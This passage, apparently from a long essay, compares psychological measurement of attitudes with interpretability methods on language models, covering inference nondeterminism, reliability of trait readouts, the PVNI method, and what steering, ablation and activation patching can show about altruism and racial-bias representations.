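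Each activation is the result of many additions, and changing their order can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) found that when a language model produces text, the order changes mainly because of batching. A server processes requests from several users together, and its software splits up the sums differently depending on how many requests there are. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different activations when the server is busy. The study found that a common explanation, that the many cores of a graphics chip (GPU) finish in an unpredictable sequence, hardly applies here. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same answer every time. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also lists changes of hardware or software as a separate source of variation.

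Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token. The model still produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The two continuations were presumably so close in probability that a rounding difference could change which one ranked first.

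The lab then replaced the relevant routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Soon afterwards, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described a similar option in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

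Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how rounding affects activation readouts. Khatri trained 768 probes on three models to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and spam from ordinary text messages, then ran them with different batch sizes and number formats. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size typically moved an activation vector by about 1% of its length. For probes that read the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of classifications changed between runs.

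By the 20th generated token, 2.8% of verdicts changed. Nearly all the changes occurred where the two runs had produced different text. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of those cases, compared with 0.15% where the text matched. In a 32-bit format, which rounds much more finely, changing the batch size changed none of 201,960 verdicts.

Trait readouts may be more sensitive than this. Khatri tested probes on two fairly easy tasks, and a harder task would put more cases near the boundary. Many trait readouts also average over a whole response, so they include everything after the point where two texts diverge. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at zero temperature on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On competition mathematics problems, the length of its answer to the same problem varied with an average standard deviation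 of 211 tokens in bfloat16, but did not vary in the 32-bit format.

Models usually run at a temperature above zero and pick each token at random according to its probability, which adds much more variation than rounding does. Researchers can switch this off too, by setting the temperature to zero or fixing the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed controls only the variation from sampling, and that researchers need routines that don't depend on the batch to control the variation from rounding.

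Switching off sampling makes a readout repeatable but can hide variation in the model's responses. Suppose a model would respond altruistically to a certain dilemma 60% of the time when sampled. At zero temperature it may give the altruistic response every time, and the readout will miss the other 40%. Because a trait is a tendency, averaging over many sampled responses is often better than repeating one.

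Anyone who controls the software can make a model's activations free of noise, though they aren't by default. Psychologists can't remove the noise from response times. Researchers who reach a model through a company's server can't remove it from activations either, unless the company offers that option.

### The variation that remains

Getting the same score from the same prompt is a narrow kind of reliability. Generalizability theory, a branch of psychological measurement, concerns how far a score would hold under other conditions the researcher considers equally acceptable. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to language models that grade second-language learners. According to the paper, agreement between repeated runs with one prompt and one model is evidence only about that prompt and that model.

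For a trait readout that researchers use to compare models, the variance of a score can be written as a sum, if the parts are independent:

V(score) = V(model) + V(wording) + V(topic) + V(conversation) + V(extraction) + V(sampling) + V(rounding)

V(model) is the variance due to lasting differences between models, which is what the researcher wants to measure. The next three terms come from the prompt's wording, its subject and the earlier conversation. V(extraction) comes from the prompts researchers used to build the trait direction. These four terms cover only effects that differ from one model to another. A wording that adds five points to every model's score doesn't change their ranking, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether a score of 60 is high.

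Suppose, using invented numbers, that V(model) is 40, wording 15, topic 15, conversation 10, extraction 15, sampling 4 and rounding 1, for a total of 100. Switching off sampling and rounding lowers the total to 95. The table shows the expected correlation between two sets of scores for the same models.

| What changes between the two measurements | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95 / 95 | 1.00 |
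| Wording, topic, conversation and extraction prompts | 40 / 95 | .42 |
| The same, after averaging over 10 wordings, 10 topics and 10 conversations each time | 40 / (40 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 1 + 15) | .68 |
| The same, after also averaging over 10 sets of extraction prompts each time | 40 / (40 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 1 + 1.5) | .88 |

Removing the noise barely raised the figure in the second row, which would otherwise have been 40 / 100, or .40. In this example, a perfectly repeatable readout is less reliable than the IAT once the researcher changes the prompts.

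Which terms count as error depends on what the measurement is for. If a model is outgoing when it discusses parties and reserved when it discusses tax, someone who wants a single extraversion score has to average out the difference, while someone studying how the model adapts to its subject wants to keep it. Lu and colleagues tracked a model's persona through conversations, and such variation was their result. Psychologists have had a similar dispute about implicit bias. According to Greenwald and Lai, Payne and others argued in 2017 that most of its systematic variance comes from situations, and several critics replied that this argument gave too little weight to evidence of reliable differences between people.

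The extraction term is easy to overlook because researchers usually build a direction once and then treat it as fixed. Lu and colleagues built directions for 240 traits, using five pairs of prompts for each trait and generating 2,400 responses on each side. That many responses make sampling noise negligible, but they all come from the same five pairs. If pairs vary with a variance of 15 and responses to the same pair with a variance of 100 (again invented), the variance of the average is 15/5 + 100/2,400, or 3.04. Nearly all of it comes from the choice of prompts, and generating another 2,400 responses would reduce it by only 0.02.

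*PERSONA* (2026) tested one part of this by having different language models write the extraction prompts. The resulting vectors could still steer Llama-3-8B's personality effectively. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that readouts along those directions would agree, because two directions can both make a model more outgoing and still rank a set of ordinary responses differently. Extraction can also go badly for other reasons, such as a small model whose directions are not very reliable to begin with.

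### A readout designed for stability

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, set out to solve the problem of wording. Their method, Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI), places a model's neutral behaviour on a line between two extremes. They prompt the model to show a trait, to avoid it, and to answer neutrally, and average its activations in each case. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, acts as a judge and grades the trait-promoting and trait-suppressing responses from 0 to 100. The score is

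*c* = (*n* · *p*) / (*p* · *p*)

score = *s*₋ + *c* × (*s*₊ − *s*₋)

Here *p* is the usual trait direction, and *n* is the neutral mean minus the trait-suppressing mean. The anchors *s*₊ and *s*₋ are the judge's average grades for the two extremes. The method sets *c* to 0 if it falls below 0 and to 1 if it rises above 1.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the promoting mean was (4, 3) and the suppressing mean was (1, −1). Let the neutral mean be (2, 1). Then *p* is (3, 4), *n* is (1, 2), and *c* is (1 × 3 + 2 × 4) / (3 × 3 + 4 × 4), or 0.44. The neutral behaviour lies 44% of the way from the suppressing extreme to the promoting one. If the judge graded those extremes at 10 and 90, the score is 10 + 0.44 × 80 = 45.2.

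Ma and colleagues measured the Big Five traits in three models with PVNI and with three other methods: a 50-item questionnaire, a 120-item questionnaire, and the judge's grades for the model's answers to open questions. They repeated each method with ten sets of prompts and calculated the standard deviation across the sets. For the questionnaires, they reworded the items without changing their meaning. For PVNI and the open questions, they replaced the questions with others about the same trait, which is arguably a harder test. The results for extraversion follow, with the standard deviation after each mean.

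| Model | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Judge's grades | PVNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.5 ± 10.50 | 66.7 ± 12.76 | 58.82 ± 15.31 | 42.89 ± 2.49 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.5 ± 9.80 | 74.0 ± 7.05 | 39.28 ± 4.43 | 51.02 ± 1.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.0 ± 11.20 | 70.83 ± 14.91 | 36.98 ± 24.86 | 60.15 ± 5.89 |

PVNI had the smallest spread for every trait and every model, though its advantage was sometimes tiny. For Qwen's agreeableness, its standard deviation was 0.68, compared with 0.69 for the judge's grades. In a second test, Ma and colleagues kept the questions but changed the extraction prompts by rewriting the instructions that told the model to be, for example, outgoing or reserved. Qwen's extraversion score varied by only 1.60. But all ten versions expressed much the same contrast, so the score would probably vary more if other researchers wrote the instructions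 from scratch.

### Where the stability comes from

Part of PVNI's stability is a merit of the method, because a shift shared by all three mean activations doesn't affect the score. New questions may cause such a shift, for instance because they are about work instead of parties. If every mean in the example moves by (1, 1), *n* and *p* stay the same, and so does the score. The IAT similarly cancels out a person's general slowness by comparing their speed in two pairings.

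Averaging also helps, since each mean covers many responses and all their tokens. Other methods could average more as well. If rewordings have independent effects, averaging scores on the 120-item questionnaire over ten rewordings would cut Qwen's standard deviation from 12.76 to about 4.0, and averaging over 26 would cut it to about PVNI's 2.49.

The anchors are more worrying, because they could make the score stable by themselves. A model told to be very outgoing will usually get a high grade, whatever the question, and one told to be withdrawn will get a low one. Suppose the grades average 95 and 5, and each varies independently with a standard deviation of 2. If *c* were fixed at 0.5, the model's neutral activations would have no effect, and the score would average 50 with a standard deviation of 1.4. This fake measure would be steadier than PVNI was for Qwen's extraversion, yet it would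 contain no information about the model's ordinary behaviour. We would need the spread of *c* by itself to find out how much of the real stability comes from the anchors.

Clipping *c* to the range from 0 to 1 can only reduce the spread further. If two sets of prompts gave values of 1.1 and 1.3, both would become 1. Values above 1 are most likely for traits the model already shows strongly, such as Qwen's agreeableness, which scored 93.

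A small standard deviation also means less if the differences between models shrink with it. The three models' neuroticism scores ranged from 20 to 45 on the 50-item questionnaire, but only from 32 to 36 with PVNI. The reliability of a single set of prompts is the share of the variance that comes from differences between the models. Estimated from the published means and standard deviations, it is roughly .80 for PVNI and .50 for the questionnaire. PVNI is still more reliable, but by much less than its standard deviations suggest, since those were about a twelfth of the questionnaire's. Three models are far too few for a precise estimate.

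The biggest problem is that the methods disagree. Qwen's extraversion is 42.89 by PVNI and 66.7 by the 120-item questionnaire, a gap far too large to result from the choice of ten wordings. A difference in scales could explain a difference in level, since 50 on a questionnaire is the middle of the answer options and 50 on PVNI is halfway between the judge's grades (if those are symmetrical). But it would not explain why the models rank differently. PVNI ranks Mistral as the most extraverted of the three models and Qwen as the least, while the judge's grades put them in the opposite order. If both methods are supposed to measure the same trait, at least one of them is wrong, and it could be the more stable one.

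Ma and colleagues say that their main result is a reduction in variance and that a judge's preferences can affect the absolute scores. They also acknowledge that a model's neutral state may not lie on the line between the extremes.

### Averaging people

Psychologists can average as well. If one test has reliability *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* tests:

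*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For eight IATs with a reliability of .50 each, the predicted reliability of the average is 4 / 4.5, or .889. Greenwald and colleagues report a reliability of .89, close to this prediction, for people who took eight IATs over two years. They consider this high enough to assess one person, and they compare the practice with blood pressure, which researchers routinely measure several times. For the person with a *D* of 0.4, the interval would shrink from 0.55 on either side to 0.26. In *Individual Differences in Implicit Bias can be Measured Reliably*, Carpenter, Goedderz and Lai (2023) tested the same remedy with 960 people who each took several IATs.

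The drawback is the burden on participants. Eight standard IATs take 1,520 key presses, and people have to return on different days to get the full benefit. If they took all eight in one sitting, averaging would reduce the 20% of the variance that is noise but not the 30% that is specific to the day. The expected correlation with another such sitting would be .50 / (.50 + .30 + .20/8), or about .61. Even with unlimited tests in each sitting, the correlation would reach only .50 / .80, or about .63.

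Repeating a measurement on a model takes little compute. Ma and colleagues needed about two GPU-hours to measure all five traits in one model, with no fatigue or memory carried over between rounds. But a researcher who collects 1,000 responses to a single wording has the same problem as the psychologist with one long sitting. In the invented example, those responses would average out the sampling noise but leave the reliability across fresh prompts at about .42. To raise it, the researcher would have to write new wordings, choose new topics and extract the direction again.

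## What can steering and ablation show that experiments on attitudes could not?

A score can be perfectly reliable and still measure something that has no effect on behaviour. This was a practical worry for psychologists, many of whom hoped to reduce discrimination or addiction by changing the automatic associations behind them. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) pooled 492 studies of such treatments, with 87,418 participants. The treatments changed implicit scores, though mostly by less than 0.3 standard deviations. They hardly changed behaviour, and there was no sign that the changes in scores caused those changes in behaviour.

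### Scores that moved without the behaviour

The treatments had little in common. Some researchers showed people pictures of admired Black people and despised White people, some asked people to respond without bias, and some had them hold a long number in memory during the test. An ordinary meta-analysis needs studies that all make the same comparison, so Forscher and colleagues used network meta-analysis, which also draws on indirect comparisons. If some studies compare A with B and others compare A with C, subtracting one result from the other gives an estimate of the difference between B and C. Treatments that directly weakened an association, as the pictures were meant to, lowered implicit scores by 0.23 standard deviations compared with a neutral condition, while threats to a person's identity raised them by 0.08. The estimated gap between the two is 0.31, even if no study compared them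 directly. This method assumes that a treatment has the same effect regardless of what it is compared with, and a statistical test found no significant departure from that assumption.

Only 94 of the 571 samples included a measure of behaviour. Directly weakening an association changed behaviour by 0.10 standard deviations, which Forscher and colleagues classify as trivial. Threats changed behaviour more (0.39), but in the same studies they barely changed implicit scores (0.05).

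To test for mediation, Forscher and colleagues multiplied the treatment's effect on the implicit score by the relation between score and behaviour after controlling for treatment. None of the products differed significantly from zero. They could hardly have been large, because an effect of 0.23 standard deviations corresponds to a correlation of about .11, and implicit scores correlated with behaviour at only .09 on average. Even if that whole correlation were causal, the mediated effect would be about .11 × .09, or .01.

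Forscher and colleagues offer four explanations. First, some of the behaviours may have been too weakly related to the association. For example, they counted a decision about donating to children in South African or Colombian slums as a relevant behaviour for a test on Black and White people. Second, the treatments may also have triggered something else that pushed behaviour the other way. Third, noisy measurement may have hidden a real link, and some treatments changed how people did the test without changing the association, most obviously those that told people to fake their responses. Fourth, the associations may be causally inert, a "scar" left by a society that keeps pairing certain things. They would then help to predict behaviour without causing it, much as life expectancy does for a population.

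The scar explanation is hard to reconcile with experiments on new attitudes, which the meta-analysis left out. In a 2012 study by Smith, Ratliff and Nosek, people learned that a policy proposal came from Democrats or Republicans. Their implicit attitudes towards the proposal fully accounted for the effect of this information on their stated opinions, although opinions are not behaviour. To settle the matter, Forscher and colleagues call for a procedure with "a robust and unambiguous causal impact" on the associations themselves.

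### Why nobody could set the attitude

Such a procedure is hard to find because a psychologist can only treat the whole person. A film about admired Black people may weaken an association, but it may also improve the viewer's mood, suggest what the researcher hopes to find and remind the viewer of fairness. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, calls interventions like this fat-handed, because they change several variables at once, and soft, because they influence a variable without fixing its value.

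Random assignment doesn't solve the problem, because it assigns the film and not the attitude. The people who see the film are similar, on average, to those who don't, but the viewers whose scores change most may simply be the most attentive or sympathetic, and they might have behaved differently anyway. Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, warn that even experiments cannot overcome some threats to conclusions about mediators.

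Causal theory has a notation for what is missing. E(*Y* | *X* = *x*) is the average of *Y* in the cases where *X* happens to equal *x*. E(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)) is the average of *Y* when someone sets *X* to *x* and leaves everything else that doesn't depend on *X* alone. The two can differ a great deal. Take the small network from earlier whose next step computes 2 × the first coordinate + 0 × the second, and suppose that half of its activations are (1, 1) and half are (0, 0). Whenever the second coordinate is 1, the output is 2. But if a researcher sets the second coordinate to 1 in every case, the output is still 2 in half of them and 0 in the rest:

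E(output | second = 1) = 2

E(output | do(second = 1)) = 1

Setting the first coordinate to 1 always makes the output 2. An observer who only recorded the activations could not have told the two coordinates apart.

Probing is only observational, so it cannot establish a cause. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner favour an account of causation in which *X* directly causes *Y* if some intervention on *X* would change *Y* while every other variable stays fixed.

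Researchers can come close to meeting that condition with a language model. If they change an activation at layer 20 while the model processes a token, the prompt, the weights and everything computed in layers 1 to 19 for that token stay unchanged. They can also run the model on the same prompt without the change. A psychologist can't find out what a particular viewer would have done without the film, so has to compare groups.

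The comparison is cleanest for the next token. Once the change alters a word, the model takes that word as input at the bottom layer, so its processing of the rest of the response can differ at every layer. A long steered response therefore reflects both the added vector and the model's own new words.

### Adding, removing and copying

Steering tests whether increasing a feature's activity is enough to produce a behaviour, while ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on that feature. The two results can differ. Suppose a model gives money away if either of two features is active. Activating one is enough to make it give, but ablating that feature makes no difference while the other is active. If giving requires both features, ablating either one stops it, but activating only one may do nothing.

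Ablation can also miss its target because networks often spread information over many neurons and several directions. Millière and Buckner describe a more thorough method that Ravfogel and others published in 2020. To remove the difference between singular and plural nouns, for example, researchers train a probe to detect it and delete the direction that the probe uses. They then train a new probe on what remains, delete its direction, and repeat the process. If the model then starts making grammatical errors, it was probably using the information.

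Researchers can also copy an activation from one run into another, which is usually called activation patching. In Millière and Buckner's example, a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and the same sentence about Germany with "Berlin". Researchers save the activations from the France run, then repeat the Germany run with one component's activations replaced by the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information that helps determine the answer. Patching has an advantage over adding a large multiple of a vector because the model itself produced the copied values.

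Transfer makes it possible to measure mediation directly. Let *Y*(*t*, *m*) be the behaviour under treatment *t* when the intermediate variable has the value *m*, and let *M*(*t*) be the value it naturally takes under that treatment. With 1 for treatment and 0 for no treatment, the part of the effect that passes through the intermediate variable is

indirect effect = E[*Y*(1, *M*(1))] − E[*Y*(1, *M*(0))]

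To measure the last term, a psychologist would need people who have seen the film but have the attitudes they would have had without it. No such people exist, but a researcher can put a model in the equivalent state. Suppose that a model gives away $15 by default and $60 when prompted to be altruistic. The researcher then keeps the altruistic prompt but holds the activations at their default position along the altruism direction, and the model gives away $25. Of the $45 increase, $35 depended on the change along that direction, and the other $10 came from other effects of the prompt.

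### Race or colour

Language models tend to reject racial stereotypes when asked about them directly but reproduce them in word-association tasks, a pattern psychologists will recognise. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside Llama 3 70B, comparing the base version with the aligned version, which had further training to make it helpful and safe.

The 9,232 prompts came in matched indirect and direct forms. An indirect prompt might ask the model to write "black" or "white" after each of the words "walkman" and "grenade", using each colour word once. The direct form asks how far the model agrees that one colour word is more related to "grenade" and the other to "walkman". Other prompts used words for guilt and innocence, or pleasant and unpleasant adjectives. The table shows how often the models linked "black" with the negative word, or agreed with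 such a link.

| Prompt | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Indirect | 64.1% | 91.4% |

A model with no bias would score about 50% on the indirect prompts. Alignment nearly eliminated the bias in direct answers but made it much stronger in indirect ones.

Sun and colleagues also tried two variations on the indirect prompts. When they replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model's figure fell to 38.5%. When they told it to consider black and white purely as colours, the figure was 93.6%, almost the same as with the original prompts, so the model had apparently been treating the words as colours already. They suspected that its safety training takes effect only when the model represents race, which it doesn't do when the words are ambiguous.

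They then used a transfer test on the smaller Llama 3 8B to find out what the activations for "black" and "white" represented. They copied these activations from an indirect prompt into a new prompt, which asked whether the neutral word "something" referred to race or colour, and used them to replace the activations for "something". Their race-blind score is the change in the probability of the answer "color" minus the change in the probability of "race", averaged over the layers they copied from. If copying raised "color" from 40% to 50% and lowered "race" from 40% to 31%, the score would be 0.10 − (−0.09) = 0.19.

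The aligned model scored 0.188 on the ordinary indirect prompts and 0.189 on those that mentioned colours explicitly. It scored −0.345 on names, so it could represent race when the prompt made it obvious. The base model scored −0.022 on the ordinary prompts, with no strong leaning either way.

This shows what the activations represent, but not whether that representation affects the bias. To test that, Sun and colleagues recorded the activations for the two words in the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them while the model processed the indirect prompts. The aligned model's bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, a little over half of the excess above 50%. Links between "black" and weapons fell from 90% to 57.5%. Replacing activations in only ten layers at a time worked well in early layers, such as 5 to 14, but had little or no effect after layer 18. By then, information about the words'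 meaning had presumably already passed to the tokens that follow them.

Sun and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which is closer to educating a person. They trained the model on 431 examples in which an ambiguous question about black and white received an answer about race. The bias fell further, to 42.4%. But many of the example answers described discrimination, so the model may have learned to bring up unfairness as well as to read the words as racial. Like showing someone a film, fine-tuning can change several things at once, so the smaller effect of copying activations is better evidence about the cause.

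That evidence is also incomplete, because any foreign activation might disrupt the answers and push them towards 50%. A good control would be to copy in activations from a phrase that has nothing to do with race. The experiment also doesn't establish the last step of the explanation, that representing race triggers safety training. Researchers could test this step by copying in the racial activations and ablating whatever makes the model cautious, which should bring the bias back if the explanation is right.

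Sun and colleagues set out to explain the contrast between unbiased direct answers and biased indirect ones. The 70B model showed this contrast, but they intervened on the aligned 8B model, which didn't show it because it gave biased answers to 61.1% of the direct prompts. The mechanism may well be the same in the larger model, but testing that would require a separate experiment.

Even so, the study revealed something about an indirect measure that response times alone could not have. Much of the 91.4% figure seems to reflect what the model associates with colours, although it looks like evidence of a strong racial attitude. Sun and colleagues still count the result as bias, because a reader could reasonably take the answers as racial, but the internal evidence suggests that it is mostly not an attitude towards people.

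### Generous choices and forgiving words

The altruism direction that Sun and Zhang built for Qwen 2.5-7B is a more direct counterpart to an attitude. They steered the model by adding this direction, multiplied by a coefficient *β*, at layer 20 as it wrote. A positive *β* pushes the model towards altruism and a negative one away from it. The model then played six games from experimental economics, each time stating its decision and briefly justifying it. In the Dictator Game, it receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. It gave $15 on average without steering and $55 with *β* = 3.

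The reasons the model gave changed along with the amounts. In the same game, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per response at *β* = −3, 0.2 times without steering and 0.02 times at *β* = 3. Use of the word "kind" increased over the same range, from zero to 1.1 times per response. So the direction affects more than the model's tone. The vector may have changed the decision directly, or it may have changed the justification, which could then have influenced the amount if it came first. Steering only at the point where the model writes the amount would help to separate these two effects.

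Steering away from altruism worked badly. Offers fell slightly as *β* decreased to −2, but stronger negative steering raised them again in the Dictator Game and in the Ultimatum Game, where the other player can reject the offer. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the opposite end of the same direction. Large positive or negative values of *β* also made the responses less coherent, and the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Sun and Zhang therefore concentrated on values between −3 and 3.

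These steering experiments do not test whether the direction is necessary for Qwen's generosity. Negative steering pushes the model towards the far end of the direction, whereas ablation would remove the direction's contribution. If Qwen still gave $15 after ablation, its normal generosity would not depend on the direction, even though steering along it can make the model generous.

Sun and Zhang repeated the procedure for forgiveness. When *β* was positive, another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated the responses as more forgiving in every game, but this time the choices became less forgiving in several games. One was the Trust Game, in which any money the model sends to its partner triples in value and the partner decides how much to return. In this version, the partner had already kept everything once. Under strong steering, the model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent only around $30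 as a careful first step. Without steering, it tended to write sympathetically about the partner's difficulties and consider what it might gain by investing.

The vector may represent the language of forgiveness. Sun and Zhang built it from written responses that the same GPT model had graded, so it could plausibly capture what that grader likes to read. Or the amount of money may be a poor measure of forgiveness, because someone can forgive a partner and still not want to risk $100 on them. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but a researcher who had looked only at the ratings would have reported a clear success. The results for altruism were similar in a game where the model makes amends for an earlier loss it caused. Between *β* = 0 and *β* = 5, the altruism ratings tripled while the payments rose by only 50%.

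Another comparison gives the labels more support. Sun and Zhang built a separate vector for expecting other people to be altruistic, and had the model predict how much the other player would give. Steering with this vector shifted the predictions more, and more reliably in the intended direction, than steering with the vector for the model's own altruism. If both vectors represented only general niceness, they should have worked about equally well. The case would be stronger if the reverse comparison showed that the expectation vector influences the model's own giving less than the altruism vector does.

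### How far an intervention reaches

Interventions on activations can rule out several explanations that Forscher and colleagues could not. Researchers set the intermediate variable themselves, so unnoticed differences between participants cannot explain its relation to behaviour, and random error in measuring it doesn't matter. If a direction were only a leftover trace, careful steering and ablation would not change behaviour. Qwen's altruism direction clearly does affect behaviour.

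But someone still has to choose which behaviour should change, as the dispute over what counts as forgiving in the Trust Game shows. Steering can also be unreliable or fat-handed, meaning that it affects several traits at once, so an exact change to a vector may not produce an exact change in a trait.

Sun and Zhang established that adding three times this vector at layer 20 of Qwen 2.5-7B makes the model give more in the Dictator Game. This is a causal fact about one direction, one behaviour and one setting, and psychologists have nothing comparable for any attitude. Calling the direction "altruism" further implies that it would matter in situations unlike the moral dilemmas it came from, and that the model also relies on it when nobody is steering.

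## When does steering change behaviour without confirming the measurement?

Researchers test a direction by steering the model along it, but a readout is meant to measure where the model lies along that direction without steering. Steering supports the readout only if the model normally uses the direction, the effect also occurs within the range of ordinary responses, and the vector changes the labelled trait without changing many others. Steering can change behaviour as expected even when one of these conditions fails. Conversely, ablating a direction the model uses may leave behaviour unchanged, because the rest of the network may compensate.

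### Routes the model never takes

Suppose the amount of money a model gives away depends on two coordinates of an activation:

amount = $10 × first + $10 × max(0, second − 3)

The last term is zero unless the second coordinate is above 3, and in ordinary responses that coordinate never exceeds 2. If the coordinate happens to be higher in altruistic responses, it makes a good altruism readout. Steering works too, because raising the coordinate to 6 is enough to add $30. But without steering, the coordinate has no effect on what the model gives, so it doesn't mediate the model's normal generosity.

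*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a steering vector as a "control handle" on a concept. The claim that the model itself represents the concept this way needs more evidence, for example that the vector still works on other kinds of input.

Nobody knows a real network's normal routes in advance, so it is hard to tell how often steering takes an abnormal one. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted routes in four language models, ranging from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The planted units were inactive on every test prompt, so the models answered as before, but the units could fire if an intervention pushed activations out of their usual range. Liu and Chen then intervened on prompts such as "The king from Paris said that" to make the model continue with "she" instead of "he". They checked each success with the planted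 units switched off. If the answer flipped back, the intervention had worked by a route the model never uses without intervention.

Checking how far the altered activation lies from natural ones failed to identify successes by the wrong route. If the check worked, then in a random pair of successes, one by the wrong route and one by the right route, the wrong-route activation would usually be further away. On the pronoun task, it was further from its nearest natural activation in only 21% to 46% of pairs, while guessing would be right in 50%.

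Liu and Chen did better by looking at later layers. They reran each intervention while confining every later neuron to the range it occupies when the model gives the same answer without intervention, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test identified the wrong-route success in 82% to 100% of pairs if the planted route pushed individual neurons out of their usual ranges. If every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the figure fell to between 39% and 70% in the three larger models.

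In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual ranges. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did so on a grammar task, but only after Liu and Chen had prevented the intervention from using the directions most likely to hold the real information. Interventions trained to produce a chosen answer were especially good at finding the planted routes. Trait directions are usually calculated from averages, not by searching for whatever changes the answer, so they may be less prone to this problem, but nobody has run the same test on traits.

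### Shifts far outside the natural range

Suppose a model's altruism projection has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 across its ordinary responses. If the scores are normally distributed, about 95% of them lie between 6 and 14. A researcher who adds 20 by steering moves an average response to 30, ten standard deviations above the mean. The model's behaviour at 30 is poor evidence about the difference between 8 and 12, the kind of difference a readout is meant to measure.

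Real experiments often use large shifts. Adding half of Sun and Zhang's altruism vector is enough to move a response from the midpoint between the non-altruistic and altruistic means to the altruistic mean. Sun and Zhang added six times that much at *β* = 3. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, mention experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15. They tested three common kinds of intervention and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

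Even copying natural values from one run to another can produce an unnatural activation. Suppose that natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, and that a researcher copies the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), lies outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. If later layers ignore the direction in which the activation has moved, the output stays the same and the departure may be harmless. Grant and colleagues call a departure "pernicious" when it activates hidden routes or changes behaviour in ways that the researcher isn't checking.

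Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under realistic assumptions, almost surely no prompt puts a model in exactly the same state as steering does. Prompts are sequences of separate tokens, so they can reach only scattered points in activation space, and a steering shift will almost certainly land between them. This applies to a shift of 0.001 as much as to a shift of 20, so the proof doesn't show that steered states are far from natural ones.

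Mishra and colleagues also tried to recover prompts from activations in three small models. They succeeded with natural activations, but failed at the first token whenever they had steered the model, including with a vector for an "evil" persona. When they accepted the nearest match at each token, they usually recovered the original prompt, and the model responded to it normally. Steering had apparently not moved the model towards the state that some other prompt would produce.

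Natural activations may also lie along a curve, in which case steering in a straight line moves them off it. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compared straight and curved steering paths and found that following the curve kept a model's predictions much closer to the intended ones.

### One vector, several traits

In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) steered 14 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters towards and away from each of the Big Five traits. For each trait, they used 1,000 short first-person statements, half expressing the trait (such as "I like to see the best in others" for agreeableness) and half expressing its opposite. They recorded activations while the model answered yes or no to whether a statement described it, and again while the statement served as the model's reply to "Tell me about yourself". They then compared six kinds of vector.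 Four came from probes trained on the yes-or-no activations, and the other two were differences between mean activations, one for each way of recording.

Blas and colleagues measured the effects with a 120-item personality questionnaire and open-ended questions about what the model would do in a given situation. They raised each vector's strength step by step until a classifier judged that the text was losing fluency. On the open-ended questions, the difference between means for whole statements had the strongest effect in 89.5% of comparisons. It also beat an established method of prompting for personality in 11 of the 14 models. No probe vector had the strongest effect in more than 2.1% of comparisons, even though the probes had classified new statements perfectly in every case. A direction that reads activations very well can evidently still steer them poorly. Blas and colleagues think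 the probes had learned to tell "yes" from "no".

The winning vectors often affected other traits too. Blas and colleagues tested ten steering strengths, from zero to the most effective one. As strength increased, the targeted trait's score followed a roughly straight line in 96% of cases, but so did 56% of the scores for untargeted traits. The average absolute correlation between the targeted trait and the other four was 0.7 in Gemma 3 12B and 0.4 in Qwen3-8B.

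These correlations don't measure how large the spill-over was. If openness rises in a straight line from 3.0 to 3.1 as extraversion rises from 2 to 5, the correlation is 1. Blas and colleagues also left out scores that didn't follow a roughly straight line, which probably raised the average. The classifier that scored these responses was trained on the same statements as the vectors, so a vector could raise the score just by making the model write like those statements. For the comparison with prompting, they used GPT-5.1 as the judge instead.

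Some spill-over to other traits may not be a fault, because traits are correlated in people. Conscientious people tend to be agreeable and less neurotic, and extraverts tend to be open to experience. The steered models matched such patterns in 46% of cases, and no model matched all of them. But the human patterns come from comparing different people, while steering changes a single model, so even a perfectly specific vector might not reproduce them.

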